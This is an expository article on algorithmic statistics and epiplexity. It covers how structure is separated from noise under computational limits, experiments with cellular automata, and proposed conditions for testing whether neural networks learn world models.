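Other reference machines produce the opposite result. Models must be total functions, which normally excludes universal machines. Bloem and colleagues get around this by giving a universal machine a time limit set by the Ackermann function, a computable function that eventually exceeds any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The limited machine always stops, so it is a legitimate model. It has a fixed size and compresses as well as the unlimited machine for any string whose shortest program finishes in a remotely practical time. On some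 reference machines it is the minimal model for all such strings, so none of their ordinary structure counts.

Changing the tolerance does not solve both problems. A tight tolerance makes the answer depend on the reference machine. If the tolerance instead grows with the logarithm of the data's length, it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty, so the model that contains only x loses its advantage on long strings. But the time-limited universal machine's excess is also a constant, so it then qualifies on every reference machine, and the answer is nearly zero for ordinary data.

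Bloem and colleagues suspect that structure cannot be objectively separated from noise, and they call the attempt a lost cause. They describe their arguments for this claim as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. Their constructions show the weaker result that the class of all computable models is too large for separating the two.

### Restricting the class of models

The natural response is to decide in advance which models are allowed. For a chosen family 𝒜 of sets, the restricted structure function is

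$$h_x^{\mathcal{A}}(\alpha) = \min \{\, \log|S| \;:\; x \in S \in \mathcal{A},\; K(S) \le \alpha \,\}$$

If no set in 𝒜 corresponds to running all programs for an enormous time, the rules of Othello can be the simplest good model again. Epstein concludes that the split needs substantial limits on both the models and the codes that describe them, and compares this requirement with Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory be falsifiable. The class of all finite sets yields a short, nearly optimal description of any realistic string, so no realistic string could count against it. A class of Markov chains, which predict each bit from a fixed number of preceding bits, can fail to describe a string well and so can be falsified.

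Much of the theory still holds under the restriction. Banerjee reviews a result of Vereshchagin and Vitányi for families in which smaller members can cover any larger member with little waste. Within such a family, one can still move bits from the residual part to the model part without lengthening the total, and the restricted curve can still take essentially any shape. Epstein cautions that the strings used to prove the claim about shapes are full of halting information, so the proof doesn't show which shapes real data can have.

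The restriction makes some simple structure undetectable. For example, writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another, gives the string 11011100101… A few lines of code can print this string to any length. But in the long run all blocks of a given length are equally common in it, so a Markov chain with a modest memory can predict the next bit barely better than chance.

Banerjee proves that this is unavoidable for a large range of families. The main example is a family of sets defined by linear symmetries of n-bit strings. It has at most 2 to the power n<sup>4</sup> + n members, out of 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> sets in total. Because the family is comparatively small, some set T overlaps every member hardly more than expected by chance. A computer can search for the first such T, so this T has a short description, and membership in it is a simple regularity.

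Suppose the strings are a million bits long and T has 2<sup>500,000</sup> members. In the unrestricted theory, using T as the model describes most of its members in about 500,000 bits in total, very few of which are needed to describe T. In the restricted theory, the total stays near a million bits until the model specifies the string itself. The same argument applies to every decidable family with 2<sup>poly(n)</sup> members. A failed search therefore shows only that the string has little structure of the permitted kind, not that it is random.

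### What cannot be computed or proved

The split also cannot be computed without a restriction. The parallel search through short programs approaches the structure function only from above, and nobody can tell how close it is.

The size of the minimal model is even harder to estimate, because the target K(x) is unknown. New discoveries can move the estimate in either direction. For the noisy pattern, the set of all 30,000-bit strings looks sufficient until somebody notices the repetition, which raises the estimated model part from 15 bits to 30. Replacing a table of stored games with rules, however, makes the model both better and smaller. We also cannot be sure that the 1,500 flips are noise, because they might be the output of a short program that nobody has found.

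A theorem by Gregory Chaitin also limits what anyone can prove about a string's complexity. Suppose a formal system could prove that some particular string has complexity greater than L. A program could search through all proofs, find the first such proof and print its string. The program only has to contain the axioms and the number L. If L is larger than the program's length, the program is a description of the string shorter than L, which contradicts the proof. So a consistent system that proves only true statements of this kind cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds L once L is large enough.

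Sophistication cannot exceed complexity by more than a constant, so the same limit, L, applies to it. Strings of high sophistication exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds L. Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, and contrast it with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

### Which objections remain for neural networks?

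A network design with a fixed number of weights, each stored with fixed precision, is a restricted, finite class of models. A design with a million 16-bit weights, for example, contains 2<sup>16,000,000</sup> networks. One can compute the description length and log loss of each network, so the best two-part code is computable in principle, and Chaitin's theorem is no longer an obstacle. In practice nobody can try all the networks, so a trained network gives only an upper bound on the shortest total code length, and any measurement of its model part has an estimation error.

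The halting problem also does not arise if each prediction takes a fixed number of operations. No network in the class can then act as a universal machine with an Ackermann time limit, or list all strings of low complexity as Vereshchagin's set B does. A milder form of the objection about content remains, which is that two networks with model parts of equal length may have learned different things. In the unrestricted theory, minimal models of the same size hold the same information because they are all equivalent to the same halting count, but that argument does not carry over to networks.

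One now has to choose a code for the weights instead of a reference machine. Suppose 90% of the million weights are zero. Writing out every weight at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits. Listing only the nonzero ones, with 20 more bits each for position, takes 3.6 million. The length of a model part therefore means little unless one states the code, although two networks can still be compared under the same code.

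The instability remains almost unchanged, and it can arise with ordinary data. Suppose a language model needs 30 bits to store a fact, and storing it saves 2 bits each time the fact comes up in the training text. A fact that comes up a thousand times clearly belongs in the model. One that comes up 16 times saves 32 bits, only 2 more than it takes to store, and a large body of text has many rare facts. A small change in tolerance could then move a large number of them into or out of the minimal model. The rules of Othello are far from this margin, since they take 10,000 bits to store and save about 3.5 billion compared with guessing evenly among the 60 playable squares.

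The models need a limit on running time as well as size, because without a time limit, a small interpreter for arbitrary programs would again be a nearly optimal model for almost all data. Finzi and colleagues therefore set a limit on computation before they measure the model part, and call this measure epiplexity.

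## What counts as structure for a learner with limited computing power?

Suppose the 1,500 flips in the noisy pattern came from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A program for the whole noisy string would then need to contain only the pattern, the generator and a seed of, say, 256 bits, perhaps 3,000 bits in all. Algorithmic statistics would no longer count the flips as 8,592 bits of noise. But a network trained on many such strings, each with its own seed, would predict the flips no better than if they were truly random.

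Finzi and colleagues define a good generator as cryptographers do. The generator turns k random bits into n bits, and no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can tell its output from truly random bits, except with a negligible advantage ε(k). Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. JAX, a software library for machine learning, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that good generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

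The standard measures of information all give a small value for the generator's output. Its entropy is k bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about k bits plus the length of the generator. Counting only programs that run quickly still gives a small value, because the generator itself runs quickly. But a learner starts with the output, and recovering the seed from it is hard.

Unlimited computation can also hide structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, an explainer, gives the example of all theorems that a computer can verify in the proof language Lean. A short program can list every possible string and keep those that pass the check, so the theorems have almost no structure in a theory that allows unlimited computation. A learner without time for that search would do better with a longer program that stores the patterns mathematicians often reuse.

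### Why not put a time limit on sophistication?

The obvious repair is to keep the definition of sophistication and replace K(x) with K<sup>t</sup>(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit t. The model is then the shortest program p that halts on every input and, for some input d, satisfies

$$p(d) = x \quad\text{and}\quad |p| + |d| \le K^t(x) + c$$

Finzi and colleagues show that this makes the model part trivial for every string. The model p can be an interpreter that runs its input as a program for at most t steps and prints 0 if the program has not finished. This interpreter always halts, so it is an allowed model. Its input d can be the shortest program that produces x within t steps, which puts everything specific to x in the residual part. If the tolerance c is at least the interpreter's size, no string has a model part larger than the interpreter.

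Bloem and colleagues used a similar trick against ordinary sophistication, but they needed an astronomically long time limit to match the shortest programs for practical strings. Here an ordinary time limit is enough, because the code only has to match other fast programs.

Other researchers had already changed the theory to allow for limited resources. *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (2017) studies programs with limited memory. *Relaxing the Kolmogorov Structure Function for Realistic Computational Constraints* (2022), by Lee, Finn and Ermon, proposes a version of the structure function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Their curve for a data set is the sum of the curves for its examples, and each example's curve reflects how typical it is of the set. They used these curves to pick out examples that were easy, mislabeled or from a hidden subgroup. Like Kolmogorov's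 function, theirs gives a whole curve and does not specify which point on it marks the end of the structure.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues choose a single point on the curve, the one with the shortest total code. They allow a program P as a model of n-bit strings if it can do two things within T(n) steps: compute the probability of any given string, and draw a random string from the same distribution. The probabilities must add up to 1. If 𝒫<sub>T</sub> is the set of all such programs and X is the data, the best program is

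$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

If several programs tie, the shortest one wins. The two terms at the minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the model part, and time-bounded entropy is the expected residual part. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A source that prints either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, has little of either.

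The requirement to compute probabilities rules out the interpreter with a timer. The interpreter can draw strings quickly when fed random bits, but the probability that it prints a particular x is a sum over all the inputs that lead to x, and the obvious way to find them is to try exponentially many inputs. A fast method for computing this sum would break every pseudorandom generator, since it would give each output of a generator with a k-bit seed a probability of at least about 2<sup>−k</sup>, far more than a random string of n bits could have. With exponentially more time, the sum can be computed, and an interpreter can again serve as a nearly optimal model for almost anything.

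X is a random variable, usually a whole data set, and the E in the formula is an average over the data sets the source could have produced. For a pseudorandom generator, the average is over seeds. A program with one seed written into it would assign almost no probability to the outputs of other seeds, so its average loss would be very large. If X were a single fixed string, the best program could contain the right seed, even though nobody could find it.

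This is a concession because it brings back the random source that Kolmogorov tried to do without. A real body of text exists only once, so someone has to decide what would count as another draw from the same source.

For the noisy pattern with pseudorandom flips, the definition restores the original split of about 30 bits for the model part, ignoring a constant, and about 8,592 bits for the residual part. It no longer matters whether some undiscovered short program produced the flips, as long as no program can exploit their regularity within the time limit.

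A larger budget never makes the total S<sub>T</sub> + H<sub>T</sub> longer, because every program that was fast enough before still is, but epiplexity alone can go up or down.

### What the theorems guarantee

For a good generator G and a random k-bit seed U<sub>k</sub>, Finzi and colleagues prove that

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) \;<\; H_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \;\le\; n + c$$

$$S_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \;\le\; c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

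where c is a constant and "poly" stands for any polynomial time limit. The output has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as n coin flips, and almost no epiplexity.

The proof uses any model that compresses the generator's output to build a test that distinguishes this output from truly random strings. For a fast model P, the test checks whether P gives a string a probability of at least 2<sup>−(n−t)</sup>, which would save at least t bits compared with writing the string out. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2<sup>n−t</sup> strings can pass, so a truly random string passes with a probability of at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. The generator's output can pass with a probability at most ε(k) higher, because otherwise the test would distinguish the two. Summing these bounds over t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε(k) bits on average.

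If n is a million and ε(k) is one in a billion, the saving is at most 1.001 bits out of a million. The uniform distribution already achieves a total of n + c, so a longer model can gain almost nothing. The generator, a short deterministic program, has also turned 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into about a million. Such a program cannot increase Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity by this much.

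Another theorem shows that high epiplexity is possible. It uses a pseudorandom function, which turns an input into an output that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Suppose the source uses a fixed million-bit key. It picks a random million-bit input and prints it, followed by the function's four-million-bit output. A model without the key needs about five million bits to encode this string, while a model that stores the key needs a million bits for the key and another million for the input, from which it can compute the output.

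A short program might work well for a few keys, but one that worked for many would break the function. There are few short programs, so for at least one key none of them works, and the best model for that key must be longer.

The theorem guarantees much less than the example suggests. For a key of m bits, it rules out only programs of up to about log m bits, which is 20 bits in this case. The usual security assumption makes the chance of breaking the function smaller than one over any power of m. That is enough to exclude the roughly 2m programs of up to this length, but not the vastly greater number of longer ones. A stronger security assumption would give a larger guarantee. The proof also does not identify the key. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the power-law growth they see in some natural data, so the case for large amounts of structure rests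 on experiments.

### Three rules of equal length

Their simplest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once by a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They varied the networks' size and estimated the model part with the method from *Requential Coding* (2026), which replays a network's training on samples from a teacher model.

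| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The left neighbor's value, flipped | Low | Low |
| 30 | The left neighbor's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | The cell's own value, flipped if either neighbor is 1 | Medium | High |

After 48 steps of rule 15, the flips cancel out and the row has only shifted sideways, a shift the networks learned almost at once. The loss did not fall at all for rule 30, while for rule 54 it kept falling slowly as the computing budget grew. The three programs that generated the data were equally long and required the same amount of computation, so neither the length nor the running time of a program determines how much a network can learn from its output.

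A limit on computation can't fully explain the result for rule 30, although Finzi and colleagues attribute it to the output being intractable to predict under such a limit. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, while one pass through their largest network takes tens of millions of arithmetic operations. A short simulator would be the best program for all three rules under the definition of epiplexity, and both quantities would be close to zero.

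The likely obstacle is that the 48 steps have to happen one after another and the networks had at most nine layers. In a separate experiment, a transformer learned eight steps of rule 30 perfectly. The measurements therefore describe what transformers of this kind learn from ordinary training, not what any program could do in the same time. Finzi and colleagues allow for this in principle, since one can restrict the definition to models that a given architecture and training procedure can reach. The observer is then defined by the architecture and training procedure as well as the time limit.

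### When prediction is harder than generation

A learner may need to know things that the program that generated the data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on predicting the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. To predict it well, a model has to work out the solution from the clues, even though the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards.

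They reproduced this situation with four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells. The network had to predict the final row from an initial row whose first h cells were hidden, with h between 0 and 5. Each hidden cell doubles the number of possible starting rows, so the best achievable loss is h bits. The networks reached this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h.

The program that made the data only applied the rule and deleted some cells. Epiplexity rose as the number of hidden cells, h, increased. This fits a strategy in which the learner runs the rule on all 2<sup>h</sup> candidates for the hidden cells and drops those that disagree with the output cells seen so far.

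Trying every candidate is simple but slow. In another experiment, the network could use a faster strategy. Each training example came from its own Markov chain on eight symbols, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. A table with one row per symbol lists these probabilities. The network's input was the table with h of its eight rows missing, followed by 512 symbols from the chain. It only had to look up the probabilities in the rows it was given, but it had to estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which so far.

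The best predictor only needs to look up probabilities when no rows of the table are hidden, and only needs to count when all eight are. In between, it does both, and epiplexity was highest in these cases. The networks' final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both, and the training curves suggest that they learned to look up probabilities first and to count later. The program that generates the data never counts, because it always has the full table.

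The difference arises because a generator only has to produce one outcome, while a predictor has to give a probability to every outcome. If hidden values z influence the data x, that probability is

$$P(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(x \mid z)$$

and the number of terms can be enormous. A learner that cannot afford the sum needs a shortcut, and the shortcut takes up space in the program. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that no fixed allowance covers this. In other words, a generating program of a given length could produce data whose best model is longer by any amount, even if the model has more time than the generator had. They have not proved this.

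### Moving patterns instead of the update rule

Conway's Game of Life offers a different kind of shortcut. It is a cellular automaton on a grid of square cells, with a rule that fits in two sentences. One small pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A program can find where a lone glider will be after 400 steps on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells by updating every cell 400 times, which takes 400 million updates, or by recognizing the glider and moving it 100 cells diagonally.

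The second program is faster but longer, because it has to contain a description of gliders. If the grid has many patterns, the program also has to describe the others and what happens when they collide. So the learner with less time has the larger model part. Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. A system is emergent if two observers with different time limits need about equally long models to predict a single step, but the one with less time needs a longer model to predict many steps, and the difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

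*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) studies emergence through Kolmogorov's structure function, which puts no limit on running time. Without a limit, a cellular automaton's update rule and starting grid are enough to compute every later state, so adding a description of gliders doesn't make the total description shorter.

To look for the effect in networks, Finzi and colleagues returned to rule 54, which also has gliders, and had networks predict its state 64 steps ahead. One set predicted the final row directly. Another set, which they call looped, first wrote out intermediate rows. With 16 loops, each prediction covered four steps. The intermediate rows counted toward both the computing time and the length of the code.

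At small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. Above a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly did better, and both total code length and epiplexity fell sharply. Versions with two, four or eight loops never beat the direct networks, perhaps because the slightly easier predictions did not make up for the extra rows.

Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct networks learned more and more gliders and collisions, until there was enough compute for exact simulation, which made that knowledge unnecessary. The drop in model length fits this explanation well, and it is hard to see why else a better model would be so much shorter. But the claim that the networks learned gliders is a guess from the code lengths, since the experiment did not look for gliders in the networks' internal activations.

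They regard the drop as unusual and expect the epiplexity of natural data to keep rising with compute across any realistic budget, because simulating the physics behind a photograph or a newspaper article would take too much computation. Chess is an intermediate case. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes. A program that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation also fits in a few hundred bytes, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

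A model can also learn structure when it cannot predict the exact state at all. The Lorenz equations describe a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. About 1.44 bits of information about the starting point are lost in each Lyapunov time, the time in which an error grows by a factor of 2.72. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model the starting point to only 10 bits per coordinate and trained it to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later, when about 43 bits are lost. The starting point did not help, since a model that never saw it had nearly the same loss and epiplexity. But both models had learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, which is not obvious from the equations.

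The structure of a world therefore depends on the learner's computing power. For rule 54, it is a catalog of moving patterns at one computing budget and something close to the update rule at a larger one. Like the ellipses in the network trained on orbits, the catalog is not memorization, because it works for rows the network has never seen. It may be the best description available to a learner without enough computing power to run the simulation.

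### What else the answer depends on

The order of the data matters too. A learner that sees two large primes first can predict their product exactly, but one that sees the product first can't predict the primes, because factoring is hard. In Shannon's theory, the total entropy is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for time-bounded entropy, using one-way permutations, which are reversible functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The total for input and output is larger when the output comes first, and as the input gets longer, the gap eventually exceeds any constant multiple of the logarithm of its length. They also saw a similar gap in an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton, where a transformer reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forward but not backward.

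A larger data set from the same source usually has more epiplexity, because a rare fact comes up more often and storing it is more likely to save more bits than it uses. So epiplexities are comparable only for data sets of similar size.

Epiplexity is less arbitrary than sophistication because its definition doesn't require choosing a tolerance, but a small change in the programming language can still change its value greatly. Suppose each of a million facts takes 30 bits to store in the program and shortens the encoding of the data by 32 bits. The best program stores them all, which adds 30 million bits to the epiplexity. In a language where each fact takes 33 bits to store, the best program stores none of them. Epiplexity falls by 30 million bits, while the total code gets only 2 million bits longer.

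Work from 2026 that builds on epiplexity has mostly raised questions about what it leaves out. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls epiplexity static because it measures how much structure is available regardless of how learning happens, and offers an account of the resources learning uses as a complement. The point has some force, because the time limit applies to running the best program, not to searching for it, and a learner gains nothing from a short, fast program that its training will never find. Estimates from trained networks partly avoid this problem, but they depend on the training method.

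There are also objections to using epiplexity as a training goal. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tries to choose data that increases epiplexity as quickly as possible. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) objects that existing estimates do not naturally provide a low-compute signal that a network could learn from directly, batch by batch. A network with more structure is also not necessarily better at a given task, since, as Finzi and colleagues stress, epiplexity counts bits of structure whatever they are about.

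The most important distinction for world models is between two quantities that *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls "epiplexity". One is the description length under a computing limit. The other is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable Z that identifies its environment. The two can differ greatly. If Z is the rule of an elementary cellular automaton, a network can hold at most eight bits of information about Z, however many moving patterns it has learned.

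## What test for a learned world model follows from the split?

Epiplexity measures how much structure a data set holds for a learner with a limited budget, but not whether a particular network has learned that structure. To test that, we have to compare the network's model with the best model within the budget and, if we know the process that generated the data, with that process too.

The theory suggests four conditions. Let M be the model the network implements, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible data. Let X be the data, W the process that generated X, and L(M) the length of the shortest description of M that runs within the budget.

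| Condition | Requirement | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The two-part code that uses M is about as short as any within the budget | Data |
| Minimality | No simpler model gives a total about as short | Data |
| Typicality | The residual part has no pattern that the learner could still exploit | Data |
| Correspondence | M shares most of its information with W | A known ground truth |

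This combination of conditions is inferred from the theory, and researchers have not agreed on it as a test. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* sets out the conditions that need only data, but without a limit on computation. The correspondence condition adapts a definition for control systems from *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025).

### What the conditions require

With a tolerance of c bits, M is sufficient if

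$$L(M) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{M(X)}\right] \;\le\; S_T(X) + H_T(X) + c$$

The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy on the right is the shortest total code length possible within the budget. For a network that only predicts labels from images, Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version, in which the receiver already has the images and the code covers only the labels.

Nobody knows the shortest total for real data, so we can't prove that a network meets all of these conditions. We can prove that it fails one by finding a shorter code or a simpler model that is equally good.

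As in the theory without a budget, a sufficient model should also pass the typicality test. Suppose a 200-bit program could shorten the residual part by 1,000 bits. Adding it to M would shorten the total by 800 bits, so M was not sufficient unless the tolerance was that large or the combined program is too slow for the budget. Typicality is useful because it is easier to check than sufficiency. We can encode the data with the network's predictions and run other compressors on the result. If one shrinks the file, the network has missed some structure in the data.

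Correspondence depends on the information that M and W share. Up to a logarithmic term, this is

$$I(M:W) = K(M) + K(W) - K(M,W) \approx K(W) - K(W \mid M)$$

or the number of bits that knowing M saves in a description of W. Ruffini counts any clearly positive amount as an internal model. That is too generous here, because a table of 20 million Othello games would qualify. Every game in the table obeys the rules, so the table and the rules share about 10,000 bits. But those bits make up only 0.0003% of the table's 3.1 billion.

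The test should measure I(M:W)/K(M), the share of the model that is about the world. The share of the world that is in the model, I(M:W)/K(W), also matters, because a model that contains only the fact that players never use an occupied square has only true information about the world but leaves out most of the rules.

K has no time limit in these formulas, which matters for learners with little computing time. Given enough time, a program can work out the moving patterns of the cellular automaton rule 54 from its eight-bit rule, so a catalog of those patterns counts as information about the rule. If the learner's time limit also applied to correspondence, the catalog would mostly count as foreign information, and the best model available to the learner would fail the test.

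Knowing W does not make K computable. In practice, experimenters look for particular variables of W in a network's activations.

### Hard cases

On the games it contains, the table of Othello games fails only minimality and correspondence. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* remarks of models that store everything, noise included: "A good map of Montreal is not Montreal itself!" If we average over new data sets from the same source, as the definition of epiplexity requires, the table also fails sufficiency. Encoding a new game takes roughly 320 bits with the table and 180 with the rules. For 20 million new games, the table and the residual part together total about 9.5 billion bits, compared with 3.6 billion with the rules.

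If stored length counted as complexity, a large network that has learned the rules would fail the test by a wider margin than the table. A billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to store, more than four times the length of the best code for the games. Finzi and colleagues warn that storing the weights can greatly overstate the information in them, particularly for large models trained on little data. L(M) is therefore the length of the shortest description of what the network computes. Any 10,000-bit program that makes the same predictions within the budget is enough to show that the network's model is simple.

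A complete lookup table also passes under this definition. Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe table would need an entry for each of nearly 550,000 move sequences, but it makes the same predictions as a short program for the rules, so M and the result of every condition are the same. Compressing the table would not distinguish them either, since a short program can generate the table from the rules. Li and colleagues can distinguish the two because their definition concerns a network's internals rather than its accuracy. The problem mostly disappears for larger worlds. Othello has about 10<sup>54</sup> games, assuming eight choices on each of 60 moves, so no network can get them all right by storing them.

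Two networks can also describe the same world in different terms. One might record each disc as black or white, and the other as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. If a program of t bits translates between two models in both directions, their complexities differ by at most about t bits, for the same reason that changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant. If the program is short, the choice of terms should not affect the test's result.

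*What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, a post about the paper *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, builds this allowance into its definition. It assumes that hidden variables z generate the data x through a reversible function. A network has learned a world model if its internal representation of x equals T(z), where T is a simple transformation. If T could be any transformation, the definition would be trivial. In the main theorem, T only reorders the variables and flips some of their signs. For 64 two-valued variables, specifying T takes about 360 bits, which is small compared with a 10,000-bit model.

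The hardest case is a model that is right on the training data and wrong elsewhere. Suppose all the training games come from players who never take a corner, even when they could. Adding a ban on corners might lengthen the rules by 20 bits. In a position with eight legal moves, one of them a corner, the ban shortens the description of the move by log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. After about 104 such positions, the model with the ban has the shorter total description, and sufficiency and typicality eventually exclude the true rules.

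Correspondence hardly helps. If W includes the players, the ban is true information about the world. If W is only the rules of Othello, the ban is 20 bits of foreign information in a model of about 10,000 bits, so the model still passes easily, but it will give zero or very low probability to a legal move as soon as someone plays a corner. If corners had instead never been available in the training games, the shortest rules would correctly treat them like all other squares.

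### When does a law of gravitation pay for itself?

An example with invented numbers shows how the amount of data affects the test. Suppose a network can describe eight planets either by fitting a separate orbit to each one or by using a law of gravitation. The law takes 500 bits to state, and each planet then takes 120 bits instead of 100, because the law also requires the planet's mass. But the law accounts for the slight pull of the planets on one another, which saves 0.01 bits per observation.

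| Illustrative costs | Separate orbits | Law of gravitation |
|---|---|---|
| The law | none | 500 bits |
| Eight planets | 800 bits | 960 bits |
| Model part | 800 bits | 1,460 bits |
| Saving in the residual part | none | 0.01 bits per observation |

The model part is 660 bits longer with the law than with separate orbits, so including the law shortens the total description only after 66,000 observations. Collecting that many takes more than 22 years at one observation of each planet per night. If the tolerance for sufficiency is 100 bits, the separate orbits remain sufficient until 76,000 observations, and they are also minimal until then because their model part is shorter.

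Up to that point, a model without the law can do better on the test. The planets' mutual attraction leaves a pattern in the residual part, but describing that pattern takes more bits than it saves. The separate orbits can also pass the test for correspondence, because nearly all of their 800 bits follow from the law and the planets' masses, positions and velocities. But if W takes 1,460 bits to describe, the orbits contain at most 55% of the information in it.

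With these code lengths, each planet adds 20 more bits to the model part with the law than without it, so the law's model part stays longer however many planets there are. Adding planets does spread the law's 500 bits over more data, so the law needs 8,250 observations of each planet when there are eight planets but only 2,500 when there are a hundred. If the law required only 80 bits per planet, its model part would be shorter from the 26th planet on, even if the law were no more accurate.

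A network that has learned the law can therefore fail the test because it has learned more than this data set justifies, perhaps from earlier training on other data. The number of excess bits is more informative than a pass or fail. The law's total is 560 bits too long after 10,000 observations, while the total for the table of Othello games, averaged over new data, is about six billion bits too long.

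*What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* reports a similar result for functions of two-valued variables. It measures a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term of its formula. For a single task, a solution that first recovers the hidden variables is never simpler than the best direct solution. With several tasks, recovering them becomes worthwhile if it reduces the tasks' total degree by more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables.

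The theorem that identifies the right hidden variables assumes that tasks which are simple in those variables come up more often than they would in a uniform sample of all possible functions. Under uniform sampling, every representation that preserves the information does equally well on average, so having many tasks is not enough by itself. Degree is only a rough substitute for description length, since the product of a hundred variables has degree 100 but one line of code can compute it.

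Both results suggest that a varied data set is better for learning a world model. The same 500-bit law also describes moons, comets and tides, and the bits saved by each additional use help offset the law's length.

### Does good performance require a model?

If every system that performs well had to contain a model of its world, a separate test would be unnecessary. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator must contain such a model. A regulator is a system that keeps something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex.

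Control theory has a more precise result for linear systems, the internal model principle. A controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances, even when the system it controls varies slightly, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but with a weaker notion of a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as sensor readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial. If a room stays between 19 and 25 °C whatever the thermostat does, the observer can interpret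 the thermostat as believing only that the temperature is in that range. The beliefs also depend on how the observer chooses to describe the system, so the theorem can't replace a check for correspondence.

Ruffini measures regulation by compression. The world W and the regulator R are programs that interact for a fixed number of steps. The world's output has a complexity of *a* bits with the regulator on and *b* bits with it off. The gap Δ = *b* − *a* measures how well the regulator works. For example, a thermostat that holds a room at a steady temperature makes the temperature record easier to compress.

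To draw conclusions about shared information, Ruffini assumes that each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. After we observe the output x, the probability of a particular pair of programs is about 2 to the power a − K(W, R). The complexity of the pair is K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R), and K(W) is at least about b, because the world can produce the b-bit output without help from the regulator. It follows that

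$$P(W,R \mid x) \;\le\; C \cdot 2^{\,I(W:R) - \Delta}$$

for some constant C. If the gap is 100 bits, any particular explanation in which world and regulator share only 80 bits has a probability of at most about a millionth of C.

Ruffini goes further and concludes that a low amount of shared information is very unlikely overall. The bound on each explanation does not establish this, because there may be a huge number of such explanations. In a variant of an example from Ruffini's appendix, a world prints a fixed, patternless sequence of b bits unless it receives a constant signal, in which case it prints only zeros. A simple regulator that always sends the signal achieves a gap of nearly b bits and shares almost no information with the world. There are about 2<sup>b</sup> worlds of this kind, one for each sequence, which is enough to offset a probability of about 2<sup>−b</sup> each.

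Stronger conclusions are possible for agents that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent's behavior contains an accurate model of its environment if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of simple goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains how to extract the model.

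Suppose we want to know the probability p that pressing a certain button opens a door. We offer the agent a choice between two goals for its next n presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of them with its first action. A capable agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it switches is close to np. If the agent achieves every goal of depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error of the estimate is at most

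$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For p = 0.5, n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, this is about 2.4 percentage points.

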